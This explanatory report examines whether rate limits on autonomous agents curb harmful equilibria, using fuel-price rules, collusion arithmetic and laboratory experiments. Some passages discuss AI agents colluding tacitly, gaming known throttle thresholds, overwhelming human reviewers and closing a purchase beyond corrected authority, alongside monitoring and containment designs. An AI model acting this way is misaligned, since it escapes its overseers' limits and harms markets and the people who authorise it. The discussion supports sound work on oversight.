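# Rate limits on autonomous agents: does slowing them prevent harmful equilibria?

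## What a rate limit does and what counts as a harmful equilibrium

A rate limit, or throttle, caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time. Web services have long used rate limits to stop one user from overloading a server. As companies hand pricing, trading and purchasing over to software, some researchers have proposed rate limits as a safety control too. They reason that if harm comes from agents reacting to one another, slower reactions should reduce it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of harm and on how the limit works.

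### Agents, equilibria and tacit collusion

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines an AI agent as a system that runs in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Its autonomy is how far it can choose and carry out actions without a person's approval. The report covers agents built on large language models, but chess engines, self-driving cars and simple pricing programs also run in loops. Economists use the word "agent" for any decision-maker, including someone who runs a petrol station. Verbs such as "punish" and "collude", when applied to software, describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects without implying intent.

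An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no agent gains by leaving on its own. Motorists who all drive on the left are in equilibrium, because anyone who switches sides alone comes off worse. An equilibrium need not be good. Fishing crews that each take as much as they can may also be in equilibrium, because a crew that holds back loses its catch to the others and the fish run out anyway. Reid and colleagues cite the GovSim simulations, in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Overfishing hurts the agents themselves, but other harmful equilibria benefit the agents and harm other people.

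High prices are the standard example of a harmful equilibrium. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road sell the same fuel at the same cost, and each can see the other's prices. If they competed only once, each would want to undercut the other slightly and take all the customers, and the price would fall to cost. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) uses the equilibrium of this one-off contest as the competitive benchmark. But the stations compete every day, so today's price can depend on what the rival did yesterday. This makes other equilibria possible in what economists call a repeated game. If each owner expects a price cut to set off a price war, both may keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, which is known as tacit collusion.

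Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work through the arithmetic in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, written for the European Commission. Suppose that the high price brings in a joint profit of 100 a day, 50 for each station. A station that undercuts takes the whole 100 for one day. Then the price war starts and profit falls to zero for good. The choice turns on the discount factor δ, the weight a seller gives to a euro one period from now relative to a euro today. Staying with the high price is worth

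50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth 100. The high price can last if δ is at least one half. An owner who values tomorrow at 0.9 of today compares 500 with 100 and leaves the sign alone. At 0.4 the comparison is about 83 with 100, and the owner cuts. With n sellers the threshold becomes 1 − 1/n, so three stations need a δ of at least two thirds. Collusion gets harder with numbers because each seller has a smaller share to protect and a larger one to steal.

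A rate limit can change this sum by lengthening the reaction lag, which is the time between one agent's move and the earliest possible reply by another. In the example the lag is a day, so the undercutter has the market to itself for a day. The effective discount rate is how fast future gains lose weight, counting both interest and the chance that the relationship ends, for example because one station closes. A longer lag gives the undercutter more time before the punishment starts, and the later punishment is discounted more.

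The arithmetic shows when collusion can survive, but it does not predict that collusion will occur. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers little help in predicting which of the possible equilibria an industry will reach. High prices also don't always depend on a threat. Bichler and colleagues describe simulations in which learning programs ended up above the competitive price because their price experiments sometimes happened to coincide. Such cases also count as algorithmic collusion, the usual name for high prices that learning algorithms produce without being programmed to.

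Field evidence for this comes from research on German petrol stations, cited by Bichler and colleagues. In two-station markets, margins rose by 28% once both stations had adopted pricing software, while margins at local monopolies did not change. Reid and colleagues, citing the same team's work, put the increase at roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations. The stations' software had no channel for exchanging messages.

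### Three kinds of harm

Once tacitly colluding agents reach a high price, they sustain it by leaving it unchanged, so a rate limit has no excess activity to remove. It can help only indirectly, by changing how much a seller gains from undercutting its rivals or loses when they respond.

A runaway loop is different because each agent's move pushes the other further. For example, if one bookseller's program always charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the rival's program always charges 0.99 times the first's, every round multiplies the price by about 1.29. After ten rounds, the price is more than twelve times its starting point. That takes ten seconds at one round a second, or ten days at one round a day. A rate limit doesn't stop the price from rising, but it gives someone time to notice and switch the programs off.

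In a cascade, many agents react to the same shock. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurance or energy market in which consumers' agents all shop for the cheapest offer, so a small price cut by one seller makes a large part of the market switch at once. No agent has to act more than once, so a cap of, say, five actions an hour would not prevent it. Cascades depend on synchrony, the degree to which agents act at the same moments, which is likely to be high where many agents run on the same model and read the same signals.

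Cascades and loops often occur together. If the seller in that example raises its price in response to the rush, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn. Reid and colleagues also point to the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Investigators implicated algorithmic trading in the crash.

A remedy for one of these harms can therefore be useless against another, or make it worse. Making all agents wait and then act at the same moment might interrupt a loop but would intensify a cascade. Slowing every price change delays a runaway increase, but it also delays the price cut that would have broken up collusion. The controls that Reid and colleagues list partly reflect these differences. Against destabilising loops and surges, they propose mandatory delays before a transaction takes effect, and monitoring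 that can trigger pauses or rate limits. Against collusion, they rely mainly on monitoring what agents write, how they reason and whether their prices move together, with suspension for those that collude. For a shared resource, they suggest quotas and throttling, which makes sense because each withdrawal adds a little to the damage.

### The forms a limit can take

The simplest rate limit is a cap on the number of actions per period. *Austria Lifts Temporary Restrictions on Fuel Prices* (Statement, 2026) describes a similar measure, which allowed Austrian petrol stations to raise prices on only three days a week for four weeks in the spring of 2026. A cap does not necessarily lengthen the reaction lag, because an agent with moves left can respond to a rival immediately. An agent allowed ten moves an hour can make all ten in the first second.

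A hold rule fixes an announced action, such as a price, for a set period. Western Australia applies one to petrol stations, which must report their prices by 2 pm and keep them unchanged for 24 hours from 6 am the next day, according to Consumer Protection WA's *FuelWatch breach triggers fine for Geraldton fuel station* (2026). This rule does delay responses, because a station that finds its rival cheaper in the morning cannot change its own price until the following day.

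A one-sided limit restricts moves in only one direction. Austria has had one since mid-2009, when it restricted fuel price increases to the start of business, according to VOL.AT's *Austria Extends Fuel Price Regulation Until 2028*. Stations can still cut prices at any time, so they can match a rival's cut within minutes. If prices stay high because stations fear that rivals will match their cuts, the rule doesn't remove that fear.

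A common reset time is a single moment at which all agents may act again, so by design it makes their actions more synchronized. In Germany, the law in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (2026), in force since 1 April 2026, allows fuel stations to raise prices only once per calendar day, at noon. Violations carry a fine of up to €100,000.

A pause, or circuit breaker, is a temporary stop that begins when some measure crosses a threshold; stock exchanges use them to halt trading. Reid and colleagues use "circuit breaker" for both agent-level rate limits and market-wide pauses, but a rate limit applies all the time, and agents can plan around it. A pause has no effect until it is triggered, which is why Reid and colleagues want the trigger conditions for shared resources kept secret from the agents.

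Actual rules mix these forms. The German rule combines a cap, a one-sided limit and a common reset time, and Western Australia's hold rule includes a common reset time. When margins change after such a rule takes effect, it is hard to tell which part of the rule caused the change.

### Margins and price cycles

Much of the best evidence on limits of this kind comes from petrol markets, where researchers study the margin, which is the retail price before tax minus the wholesale cost. They prefer it to the pump price because crude oil, exchange rates and taxes move the pump price by far more than any timing rule is likely to. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's quarterly *Report on the Australian petroleum market* (2026) gives an average price of 180.4 Australian cents for a litre of regular petrol in the five largest cities in the last quarter of 2025. Refined petrol at the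 international price made up 76.1 cents of that, other wholesale costs and margins 20.0 cents, and fuel excise and wholesale sales tax 66.4 cents. The remaining 17.9 cents went to the retailer, including 1.6 cents of sales tax, so the margin before tax was 16.3 cents.

Stations pay wages, rent and power out of this margin, so it is not profit. On the commission's measure, which includes sales tax, the margin ranged from 10.8 cents in Adelaide to 24.7 cents in Brisbane. A rule that shifted it by a few cents would be hard to spot on the price board but would matter a great deal to the stations.

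The other idea is the price cycle, also called an Edgeworth cycle, in which one sharp price rise is followed by many small cuts. According to the ACCC, one or more stations raise prices first and others follow, then prices fall slowly until the next jump. Retailers' decisions drive the cycle, not changes in wholesale cost. The ACCC found that in 2025 a full cycle took about five weeks in Sydney, six in Melbourne, six and a half in Brisbane and two and a half in Adelaide. In Perth, the capital of Western Australia, it took one week. In each of the five cycles to early June 2026, Perth's average price rose from its low to its peak in a single day, from Tuesday to Wednesday, and then fell for six days. In Sydney's last five recorded cycles, the rise took 12 to 16 days. By early June 2026, cycles had been mostly absent from the four other cities since war broke out in the Middle East in late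 February.

Price cycles make petrol data easy to misread. Comparing a Tuesday with a Wednesday in Perth measures the cycle, so a fair comparison needs averages over whole cycles. Even the average can mislead, because drivers who know the pattern fill up when prices are near their lowest and pay less than the average suggests. Cycles are also hard to classify as competition or coordination. The long fall in prices looks like competition, since each station cuts its price to win customers, but the jump looks more like coordination because it works only if the other stations follow.

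### Three views of rate limits

On one view, rate limits are a sound precaution because slower agents give people time to step in, and fewer price changes make a market easier for customers to follow. Lawmakers in Germany's Bundestag designed the noon rule to curb how often stations raise prices, after the federal cartel office called the frequency of price changes problematic.

Critics reply that such limits backfire because they discourage undercutting or give the agents a shared moment to raise prices. They can cite *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), the first evaluation of the German rule, which estimates that petrol margins rose by 5–6 euro cents a litre and finds no significant effect on diesel.

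Others think that frequency is the wrong thing to regulate. They put more weight on how much agents can see of each other's moves and whether some can react faster than the rest. Ivaldi and colleagues lend some support to both views, since they list frequent interaction and market transparency among the conditions that make collusion easier.

The disagreement is about four questions. Does a longer reaction lag make undercutting profitable, or are the delays that regulators can realistically impose too short to sway a patient seller? Does acting at the same moment help agents coordinate, and if so, does that outweigh the effect of the delay? Does it matter whether the limit applies to price increases, price cuts or both? Would AI agents respond to such limits as petrol retailers have?

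## The case that rate limits are a sound safety control

Two groups make this case for different reasons. Lawmakers in Germany and Austria limited fuel price increases mainly so that drivers could rely on the prices they see. Researchers who study the governance of AI agents want limits mainly to contain damage until a person steps in. A limit that serves one aim may do little for the other.

### What lawmakers wanted from the fuel rules

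At the end of 2025, German petrol stations changed their prices 22 times a day on average, and 13% changed them more than 30 times. Germany's governing parties cite these figures in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), the bill that became the noon rule. The average was only four or five in 2012, when the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, first asked the government to consider an Austrian-style limit. The Bundesrat (2025) cited that earlier figure when it repeated the request.

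The bill's sponsors describe drivers who pick a station in a price-comparison app and find on arrival that the price has changed. Economics minister Katherina Reiche (2026), in *Rede der Bundesministerin für Wirtschaft und Energie, Katherina Reiche, zum Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket*, told parliament that with up to 50 changes a day, even the best app doesn't help someone who arrives just as the price has gone back up. The sponsors wanted fewer increases so that drivers could trust the listed prices and use them to choose a station, but they left price cuts unlimited to preserve competition.

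They also expected the legislation to hold prices down, but it included tougher antitrust powers over fuel wholesalers as well as the noon rule. They were more cautious about the rule itself, conceding that stations might add a risk premium because they could no longer raise prices at will. They took the noon deadline from Austria, acknowledged there was no evidence yet on which hour would suit Germany best, and required the economics ministry to report on the results after a year.

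Austria's economics minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, went further when he extended the Austrian rule to the end of 2028, giving it part of the credit for cheaper petrol. Petrol cost 17.7 cents a litre less in Austria than the euro-area average and 21.4 cents less than in Germany. VOL.AT reports that the reasons for the extension were stable rules, stronger competition and noticeably lower prices. The price gap is weak evidence that the rule works, because pump prices include taxes, which differ between countries, and the gap for diesel was only 5.7 cents although the same rule applies to it. Austria's finance minister, Markus Marterbauer, had also recently complained that falling world prices were not reaching Austrian drivers.

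### Prices that buyers can compare

The lawmakers' main argument is that a low price attracts fewer drivers if it might rise before they arrive. Suppose the nearest station charges €1.75 a litre and another, ten minutes away, charges €1.70. On 40 litres the trip saves €2. If there is an even chance that the second station will raise its price by 8 cents before the driver arrives, the expected price there is €1.74 and the expected saving falls to 40 cents. Most drivers would not make the trip for that. The cheaper station then wins few customers with its low price and has less reason to offer it.

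A ban on increases before noon removes that risk. A driver who sets out at 9 a.m. will find the same price or a lower one. If more drivers make the trip as a result, a price cut brings in more business and competition increases.

Experts who advised the Bundestag's economics committee largely accepted the first half of this argument. In the transcript of the committee's hearing, *Wortprotokoll der 29. Sitzung* (2026), Jens-Uwe Franck, a competition lawyer at the University of Mannheim, agreed that fewer price changes would lower search costs, the time and effort that buyers spend finding a good price. Tomaso Duso chairs the Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Professor Tomaso Duso für die öffentliche Anhörung* (2026), he observed that drivers were managing less and less often to fill up when prices were low, and he welcomed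 the rule as a guide for consumers that could also dampen price swings. In a comment for the DIW Wochenbericht (2026), a research institute's weekly, Duso had argued that the Austrian model protects drivers from sudden price jumps without disabling competition.

The second half, that easier comparison leads to lower prices, had less support. Justus Haucap, an economist at the University of Düsseldorf, wrote that the rule could make prices easier to compare but that studies have had mixed results on whether it lowers them. For prices to fall, enough drivers must switch stations over a few cents, and stations must lose more to better-informed drivers than they gain from predicting one another's prices.

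Duso thought the outcome would depend partly on what the apps display. Austria's official comparison site shows only the cheapest half of prices, so a station needs a low price to appear. Duso told the committee that, according to research, this does the most to hold prices down, and urged Germany to copy it. The lawmakers adopted the limit on price increases but not the display rule.

### Slower replies to a price cut

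The sponsors of the Bundestag bill also expected the rule to weaken stations' incentive to react almost in real time to tiny market changes. This suggests an argument about tacit collusion, since slower reactions would weaken the threat of retaliation.

The argument works only if the limit delays the rivals' reply, and one-sided limits like the German and Austrian rules do not. Franck preferred a limit in both directions, which would let stations change their prices perhaps every two hours. That would delay retaliation, although two hours is short for a seller who expects to face the same rivals for years.

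The Bundesrat had asked the government to examine another version, in which a station would have to wait, for example, three hours after any price change before raising its price. A station that cut its price could then not raise it again for three hours, but its rivals could still match the cut immediately.

This argument has the least official backing of the four. The bill's sponsors did not present the noon rule as a remedy for collusion, and Reid and colleagues do not recommend delays for that purpose.

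### Time for people to step in

For AI agents, the main argument is that people must be able to keep up with agents to supervise them. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster and in greater numbers than reviewers can check. Overloaded reviewers may trust the system too readily or approve requests without reading them.

A rate limit puts a ceiling on the damage in the meantime. Suppose an agent may take r actions an hour, each action can cost at most c, and people need T hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. The loss then cannot exceed

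r × c × T.

A purchasing agent limited to five orders an hour, each worth at most $200, can waste no more than $3,000 in three hours. At 1,000 orders an hour, it could waste $600,000 in the same time. The limit works whether the cause is a bug, a bad instruction or an attack, so nobody has to predict the fault. But it needs a maximum size for each action, because otherwise a single order could do all the damage. The limit also applies to only one agent, so fifty copies with the same fault could lose fifty times as much.

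A delay before a transaction takes effect also protects people because, as Reid and colleagues write, it can "lengthen the window in which providers, regulators, and other agents can respond". In their example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

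A cap on actions per hour would not have helped, since the agent made only one purchase. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask for confirmation before it commits to the final deal, and that the marketplace could provide a cooling-off period in which the company could still cancel the deal.

Slowing agents down helps only if someone uses the extra time to check their actions. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each action can check 30 an hour, but ten agents capped at five actions an hour can produce 50. An operator therefore has to set the caps for all its agents together, based on how much its reviewers can handle, and give someone the authority to stop the agents. Reviewers must also be able to notice the harm. A run of mistaken orders shows up in the accounts, whereas prices that stay slightly too high for months may not alarm anyone. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that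 tacit collusion is hard to establish even after the fact.

Another approach is to speed up the safeguards instead of slowing the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published on 2 September 2026, announces proposals from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The proposals include continuous monitoring and automated containment that can respond "at the speed of AI systems". The announcement doesn't mention rate limits, so it is evidence of support for automatic safeguards in general.

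Automated containment and human review can work together. Software could throttle an agent within a fraction of a second, and a person could then take an hour to find the cause. The better automated containment works, the weaker the case for slowing every agent all the time. But containment has to detect a fault before it can act, while a permanent cap limits losses even when monitoring misses the fault.

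### The limits proposed for AI agents

The most detailed proposals come from Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, in an August 2026 report written for publication by Australia's AI Safety Institute. They describe possible controls and who could apply them, but make no policy recommendations.

An organisation that runs agents can set hard limits on how many actions an agent takes in a given time, how much it consumes in total and how often it uses a particular tool. The limits can apply to one agent or to a group that works together. On the open internet, no common authority can impose rules on every agent, so limits on its own agents are among the few safeguards an organisation can count on. Reid and colleagues warn that choosing the thresholds is not simple.

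When agents from several organisations share a platform, its operator can do more. Reid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler case, a team of agents that shares a fixed daily pool of credits for a software service. Each agent gets more done by using the service freely, so together they run out long before the pool resets, and even the agents that used little have to stop. The pool already caps total use, but it doesn't divide the credits among the agents.

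Organisations that share a platform could agree to write usage limits into each agent's permissions, and the platform's operator could enforce quotas, charge for use or ration it. Reid and colleagues don't expect voluntary restraint to work, because organisations that hold back would lose out to those that don't.

Individual quotas can fail too. Suppose a reservoir can supply 1,000 units of water a day and 100 agents may each draw 10. If twenty more agents join with the same quota, the total can reach 1,200 even though every agent obeys its limit. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that the platform automatically throttle agents when their combined use passes a threshold, and pause the whole system in more serious cases.

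The trigger conditions would stay secret, because an agent that knew the threshold might draw as much as possible just before the limit took effect. If many agents did this, the threshold would cause the rush it was meant to prevent. But agents that hit a fixed threshold often enough could work out where it is, so secrecy works best if the threshold varies or the limit rarely takes effect. Secrecy also makes it harder for the organisations that own the agents to tell whether the platform treats them fairly.

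### Rules that outsiders can check

The fuel rules are public, which their supporters see as an advantage. German stations already had to report every price change for the main fuels to a unit at the federal cartel office. To find a breach, the unit only has to look for a price increase at any time other than noon. It does not need to know the station's costs, its motives or how its pricing software works. The sponsors of the Bundestag bill expected the one-off cost to public authorities to stay below €200,000.

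Another part of the same legislation is much harder to enforce. It bars fuel wholesalers with market power from charging prices unreasonably far above their costs. To prove a breach, the authorities need information from inside the company. The sponsors considered this so difficult to get that they made the companies responsible for documenting their costs.

A marketplace faces a similar choice with AI agents. It can count an agent's requests without access to the model behind it. To look for collusion as Reid and colleagues suggest, it would need the agent's messages and written reasoning, which only the agent's operator may hold. Counting requests also avoids a risk they raise, that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last.

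The count is only as accurate as the records behind it. The Bundestag's economics committee extended the German rule to all petrol and diesel fuels, including premium brands, although stations report prices for only three types. In the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026), committee members described breaches as relatively easy to detect for those three. For the other fuels, the cartel office has no automatic feed of prices to check.

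With AI agents, the inspector also has to know who is behind each one. A cap of ten actions an hour does little if one company can register fifty agents and take 500. Reid and colleagues therefore want platforms to link every agent to a verifiable person or organisation. The rule must also define what counts as an action, or an agent could bundle a hundred purchases into one order. Even perfect records can show only that agents obeyed the limit, and a petrol station can follow the noon rule every day while its margin rises.

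## The case that rate limits backfire

Critics of the fuel rules object mostly to one-sided limits. A station that may cut its price at any time but raise it only at noon cannot reverse a one o'clock cut for 23 hours, so it has a reason to set a high price at noon and cut it late. The higher German petrol margins in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* fit this objection, but Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021), in *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act*, found lower fuel prices under the Austrian rule. Economic models may partly explain the difference, since fairly small changes in their assumptions reverse the result.

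### Charging early for an increase that may not come

Suppose a litre of fuel costs a station 100 cents at noon. At 18:00 the cost will either stay at 100 or rise to 108, and the station wants a margin of 5. A station that is free to change its price charges 105 until 18:00, then stays there or goes up to 113. Under a noon rule it cannot go up at 18:00. It may therefore charge 113 from noon and cut to 105 at 18:00 if the cost has stayed put. Whatever happens to the cost, drivers pay 8 cents more for six hours out of 24, which adds

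8 × 6/24 = 2 cents

to the day's average price.

This is full insurance, because the station protects its whole margin against the worst case. Competition may force it to settle for partial insurance. Suppose a rival's price keeps the station from charging more than 109 at noon. If the cost stays the same, the day's average price is 1 cent higher than it would be without the rule. If the cost rises, the station has to stay at 109 instead of going to 113, and the average is 2 cents lower. With a one-in-three chance of a cost increase, the two effects cancel, so partial insurance need not raise prices on average.

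How far a station raises its price as insurance against a cost increase depends on the sales it would lose. Suppose that at 113 it would lose every customer until 18:00, giving up a margin of 5 cents a litre for six hours. If it charges 105 instead and the cost rises, it earns 8 cents a litre less than it wanted for 18 hours. With steady sales, the relative losses are 30 (5 × 6) and 144 (8 × 18), so the high price is more profitable on average if the chance of a cost increase is above about 21%. Few stations would expect such a jump to be that likely in a calm market, but Germany introduced its rule weeks after a war had pushed up oil prices.

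Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, studies a monopoly station that is unsure about later demand instead of cost. The station sets a price at noon and again later in the day, each time after seeing whether current demand is high or low. At noon it knows only the odds for later. It sells d − p litres, where p is its price and d is the price at which the last buyer gives up, so d is higher when demand is high. Without the rule, the most profitable price is always halfway between the cost and d. The rule prevents the later price from exceeding the noon price.

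If demand is high at noon, the rule changes nothing, because the station starts with the high price anyway. If demand is low, the station charges more than it otherwise would, because it can't raise the price later if demand picks up. If cost is zero, d is 10 in low demand and 16 in high demand, and the two are equally likely later, a station without the rule would charge 5 and 8 respectively. Under the rule, a station facing low demand at noon charges 6, then keeps that price if demand picks up and cuts it to 5 if it doesn't. The average price is 5.75 with or without the rule. Buyers are still better off under the rule, because they pay 2 less when they want a lot of fuel and only 1 more when they want little.

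The result reverses if demand can rise much further. Let d be 40 in high demand, so that a free station would then charge 20. If demand is low at noon, nobody buys at 20, but a station that posts 20 anyway can still charge it later. Denter proves that a station will do this if the gap between the two values of d is more than twice the amount by which the lower one exceeds the cost, and if high demand later is likely enough. The average price then rises and buyers are worse off.

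For values of 10 and 40, Denter's formula requires at least a 50% chance of high demand. This is stricter than necessary because the proof does not compare the price of 20 with the best price at which the station would still sell something at noon. At a 40% chance, a noon price of 20 brings an expected profit of 175 for the day, compared with about 136 for the best price below 10. The station switches to 20 once the chance exceeds 12.5%.

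Even with that correction, the average price rises only if a station would rather sell nothing for part of the day than start low. Few petrol stations see demand swing that much between noon and evening. With milder swings, the average price stays the same and buyers gain, which supports the lawmakers' case. Denter still thinks German drivers are unlikely to gain, because prices appear to have risen after the rule took effect. With more than two periods, stations would have to use their single increase to cover more possible changes in demand, which would probably give them more reason to start high. Denter leaves open how competition would affect prices. It could make a low noon price more attractive, but stations might also want to stay free to follow a rival's increase.

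### Two stations and drivers who compare prices

Obradovits had already modeled competition in *Austrian-style gasoline price regulation*, a 2012 working paper that became a journal article in 2014. The model has two identical stations and no uncertainty about cost or demand. The cost is zero, so prices in the model are margins. Each driver buys the same amount and will pay up to some maximum, say 100. Some drivers, the shoppers, see both prices and go to the cheaper station. The others fill up wherever they happen to be.

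At noon each station sets a price without knowing the other's, and these prices hold through the afternoon. In the evening, after seeing its rival's price, each station may keep or cut its own. The evening prices hold until the next noon.

Suppose a quarter of drivers are shoppers. Each station then sells to at least 37.5% of all drivers, and to 62.5% if it is cheaper. Without the rule, neither station can settle on a fixed price, because the rival could undercut it slightly and take all the shoppers. In equilibrium, both stations therefore vary their prices unpredictably (a mixed strategy) between 60 and 100. A station would earn more by charging its captive customers 100 than by pricing below 60, since 62.5% of drivers at 60 bring in as much as 37.5% at 100.

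Under the rule, both stations' evening earnings depend on the higher of the two noon prices. If the higher-priced station charged 90 at noon, it can keep that price in the evening and serve only its captive customers, so it has no reason to go below 54 to win the shoppers. Its rival can therefore take all the shoppers at just under 54, and earns the same amount. If the higher-priced station had charged 80 at noon, it would have had no reason to go below 48, and both stations would have earned about 11% less. Because a low noon price makes the evening more competitive, both stations charge more at noon.

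Obradovits finds that the two effects cancel exactly. On average, afternoon prices are higher than they would be without the rule and evening prices are lower, but the stations' expected profit for the whole day and the total that drivers pay don't change.

The loss appears once drivers can choose when to buy. Some who would prefer to buy in the afternoon now wait until evening and save money. But with fewer afternoon customers to compete for, the stations charge more at noon, which allows them to charge more in the evening too. Drivers as a group still pay the same total, so the savings of those who wait come from other drivers, and the inconvenience of waiting leaves the group worse off.

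In Obradovits's numerical example, 10% of drivers are shoppers and 60% would rather buy in the afternoon. The cost of waiting starts at zero for the most flexible of these afternoon drivers and rises for the others. In equilibrium, 28% of all drivers delay their purchase, and the inconvenience equals 7.3% of what drivers gained from the market without the rule. Drivers benefit only if waiting costs them less than about 2.5% of the maximum price. The rest lose, probably including drivers who have never heard of the rule. If everyone waits, nobody benefits, because evening prices are then the same as without the rule.

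The 7.3% loss is only an illustration, because Obradovits chose the waiting costs rather than estimating them from Austrian data. Drivers in the example also keep just a tenth of the fuel's value to them, so they lose only about 0.7% of that value. More importantly, the stations earn no more than before. If a rule of this kind raises the average margin across all sales, as early German data suggest, something other than this model's mechanism must be the cause, such as insurance or collusion.

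### Which hour to choose

In *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, which appeared two weeks before the German rule took effect, Siemroth (2026) considers only what hour the rule should allow increases and takes no position on whether the rule is wise. He starts from the fact that stations charge more in the morning, when many drivers are on their way to work and cannot shop around, and less in the evening.

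The model has two stations at opposite ends of a road. Price-sensitive drivers weigh the price against the trip, and everyone else uses the nearest station. If stations are free to set a new price every hour, they charge

price = cost + τ/λ,

where λ is the share of price-sensitive drivers in that hour and τ reflects how much drivers dislike travelling. When a limit keeps the price from going back up, stations settle on one price for several hours, and λ becomes the average share over those hours, weighted by traffic.

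This pooling lowers the average price. Suppose that τ is 10, that half of morning drivers and all evening drivers are price-sensitive, and that traffic is equal in both periods. Stations that are free to change their prices charge a margin of 20 in the morning and 10 in the evening, or 15 on average. A station that has to use one price charges a margin of 10/0.75, or about 13.3, because it would lose too many evening customers if it charged more. In this model, a one-sided limit can therefore never raise the average price, contrary to what the critics expect.

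Siemroth estimated the effect using prices from about 14,000 German stations on 15 weekdays in February 2026. The average price of standard petrol peaked at 187.9 cents a litre between 7 and 8 a.m. and was lowest, at 178.1 cents, between 7 and 8 p.m. Siemroth assumed a constant cost of 150 cents a litre and treated all drivers in the cheapest hour as price-sensitive, which implies that about 74% of drivers at the morning peak were too. Hourly sales figures are not public, so Siemroth used car counts from 870 points on federal roads instead.

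The best hour was 11 a.m. Stations would then charge a flat 180.7 cents a litre all day, because a station that cut its price in the evening would have to keep the lower price through the next morning's rush. The average price would fall by 0.2 cents a litre, or 8 cents on a 40-litre tank. The five best hours, which do not include noon, differ by only 0.003 cents.

The average change is small, but the effect on individual drivers depends heavily on when they buy. Those who fill up at the morning peak would save about 7 cents a litre, while those who already wait for the evening low would pay about 2.5 cents more.

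The ranking of hours stayed the same when Siemroth set the cost at 145 or 155 cents. But the model keeps the cost constant during the day, so stations have nothing to insure against. It also assumes that drivers don't shift their purchases to different times. The estimated saving of 0.2 cents is a tenth of the insurance premium in the fuel example above, so even a small premium could cancel it.

### Raising prices together and noticing who doesn't

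None of these models allows for tacit collusion, which many critics consider the greater danger. A station that wants higher prices normally has to raise its own first and lose customers until others follow. The large chains in Germany avoided this loss. The federal cartel office concluded in 2011 that when one raised its prices, the others reliably followed, without any agreement the office could prosecute.

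A common reset time makes this easier because nobody has to go first. Hesch (2012), in *Experimental Economics and Policy Design*, points out that the predictability meant to help drivers also helps sellers by making them less uncertain about what their competitors will do. Noon is what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option people can settle on without talking because it stands out.

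A limit that applies only to price increases adds to the temptation to raise prices, because a station can correct a price that is too high sooner than one that is too low. A station that raises its price at noon can cut it five minutes later if its rivals haven't raised theirs, but a station that holds back has to wait a day to match rivals that did.

Stations know from the clock when to change their prices, but not by how much. Hesch worries that the monopoly price could become a focal point, much as a legal price ceiling gives sellers an obvious number to aim for. The laboratory experiments that Hesch reviews did not find that sellers gather at the ceiling, but one field study concluded that credit card companies had used legal ceilings on their charges to collude tacitly. Sellers may also learn how much to change prices through repetition, as Perth's regular weekly price jumps suggest.

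The other worry is that publishing prices and holding them fixed makes cheating easy to see. Tacit collusion is fragile when a seller can offer secret discounts, because its rivals may not find out in time to respond. Hesch gives an example from Denmark, where the competition authority decided in 1993 to publish the prices buyers actually paid for two grades of ready-mixed concrete, hoping to promote competition. Within a year of the first publication, average prices had risen by 15–20%. Economists who studied the case considered whether a business upturn or a capacity shortage could explain the increase, and concluded that publication had probably weakened competition.

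Fuel prices, unlike concrete prices, are posted on roadside signs. German stations could watch each other's prices long before the noon rule, so the rule gave them little new information. A hold rule would make monitoring easier, because one check a day would be enough to catch any station that undercuts. Denter cites research on the Italian petrol market finding that large, infrequent price changes worked as a commitment and made coordination easier. But a hold rule also delays rivals' responses, which makes cheating more profitable even though it is easier to detect.

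### Laboratory tests of the fuel rules

Three teams have tested the Austrian rule in laboratory experiments, with people playing the sellers. In a laboratory, researchers can apply a rule to some groups but not others, and can prevent secret deals.

*The Effects of Gasoline Price Regulations* (Haucap and Müller, 2012) compared the Austrian rule with free pricing, Luxembourg's price ceiling and Western Australia's hold rule. As Hesch describes the design, four sellers competed in a square city with 10,000 computerised buyers. Each day had four rounds (morning, noon, afternoon and night) with different levels of demand, and each group of participants played under two of the four regimes. Prices were higher under the Austrian rule and the ceiling than under free pricing. The hold rule neither helped nor harmed buyers.

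Hesch objects that sellers under the Austrian rule could raise prices only in the first round of the day, when demand was high. They might have set high opening prices because of the demand rather than the rule. In Austria, increases come at noon, when demand in this experiment was relatively low.

Angerer (2020), in *Regulation of retail gasoline prices*, kept demand conditions the same throughout the day. Groups of five participants sold a product identified only as "good A" for 15 two-minute trading days. They could always see one another's prices but not one another's sales. The computerised buyers took account of the price and their search and travel costs. Six groups had no pricing rule, six could raise prices only at the start of a day, six set one price for the whole day, and six had a cap on their mark-up.

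When sellers could raise prices only at the start of the day, their profits were about 79% higher than in the unregulated groups. Their average mark-up over the wholesale price was 10.2%, compared with 6.5% without the rule. They began each day with high prices and lowered them slowly, and by the end of the day their mark-ups were about the same as in the unregulated groups. Angerer's explanation is that a low opening price would have limited their options for the rest of the day. They were not protecting themselves against a rise in cost, because the wholesale price did not change during the day.

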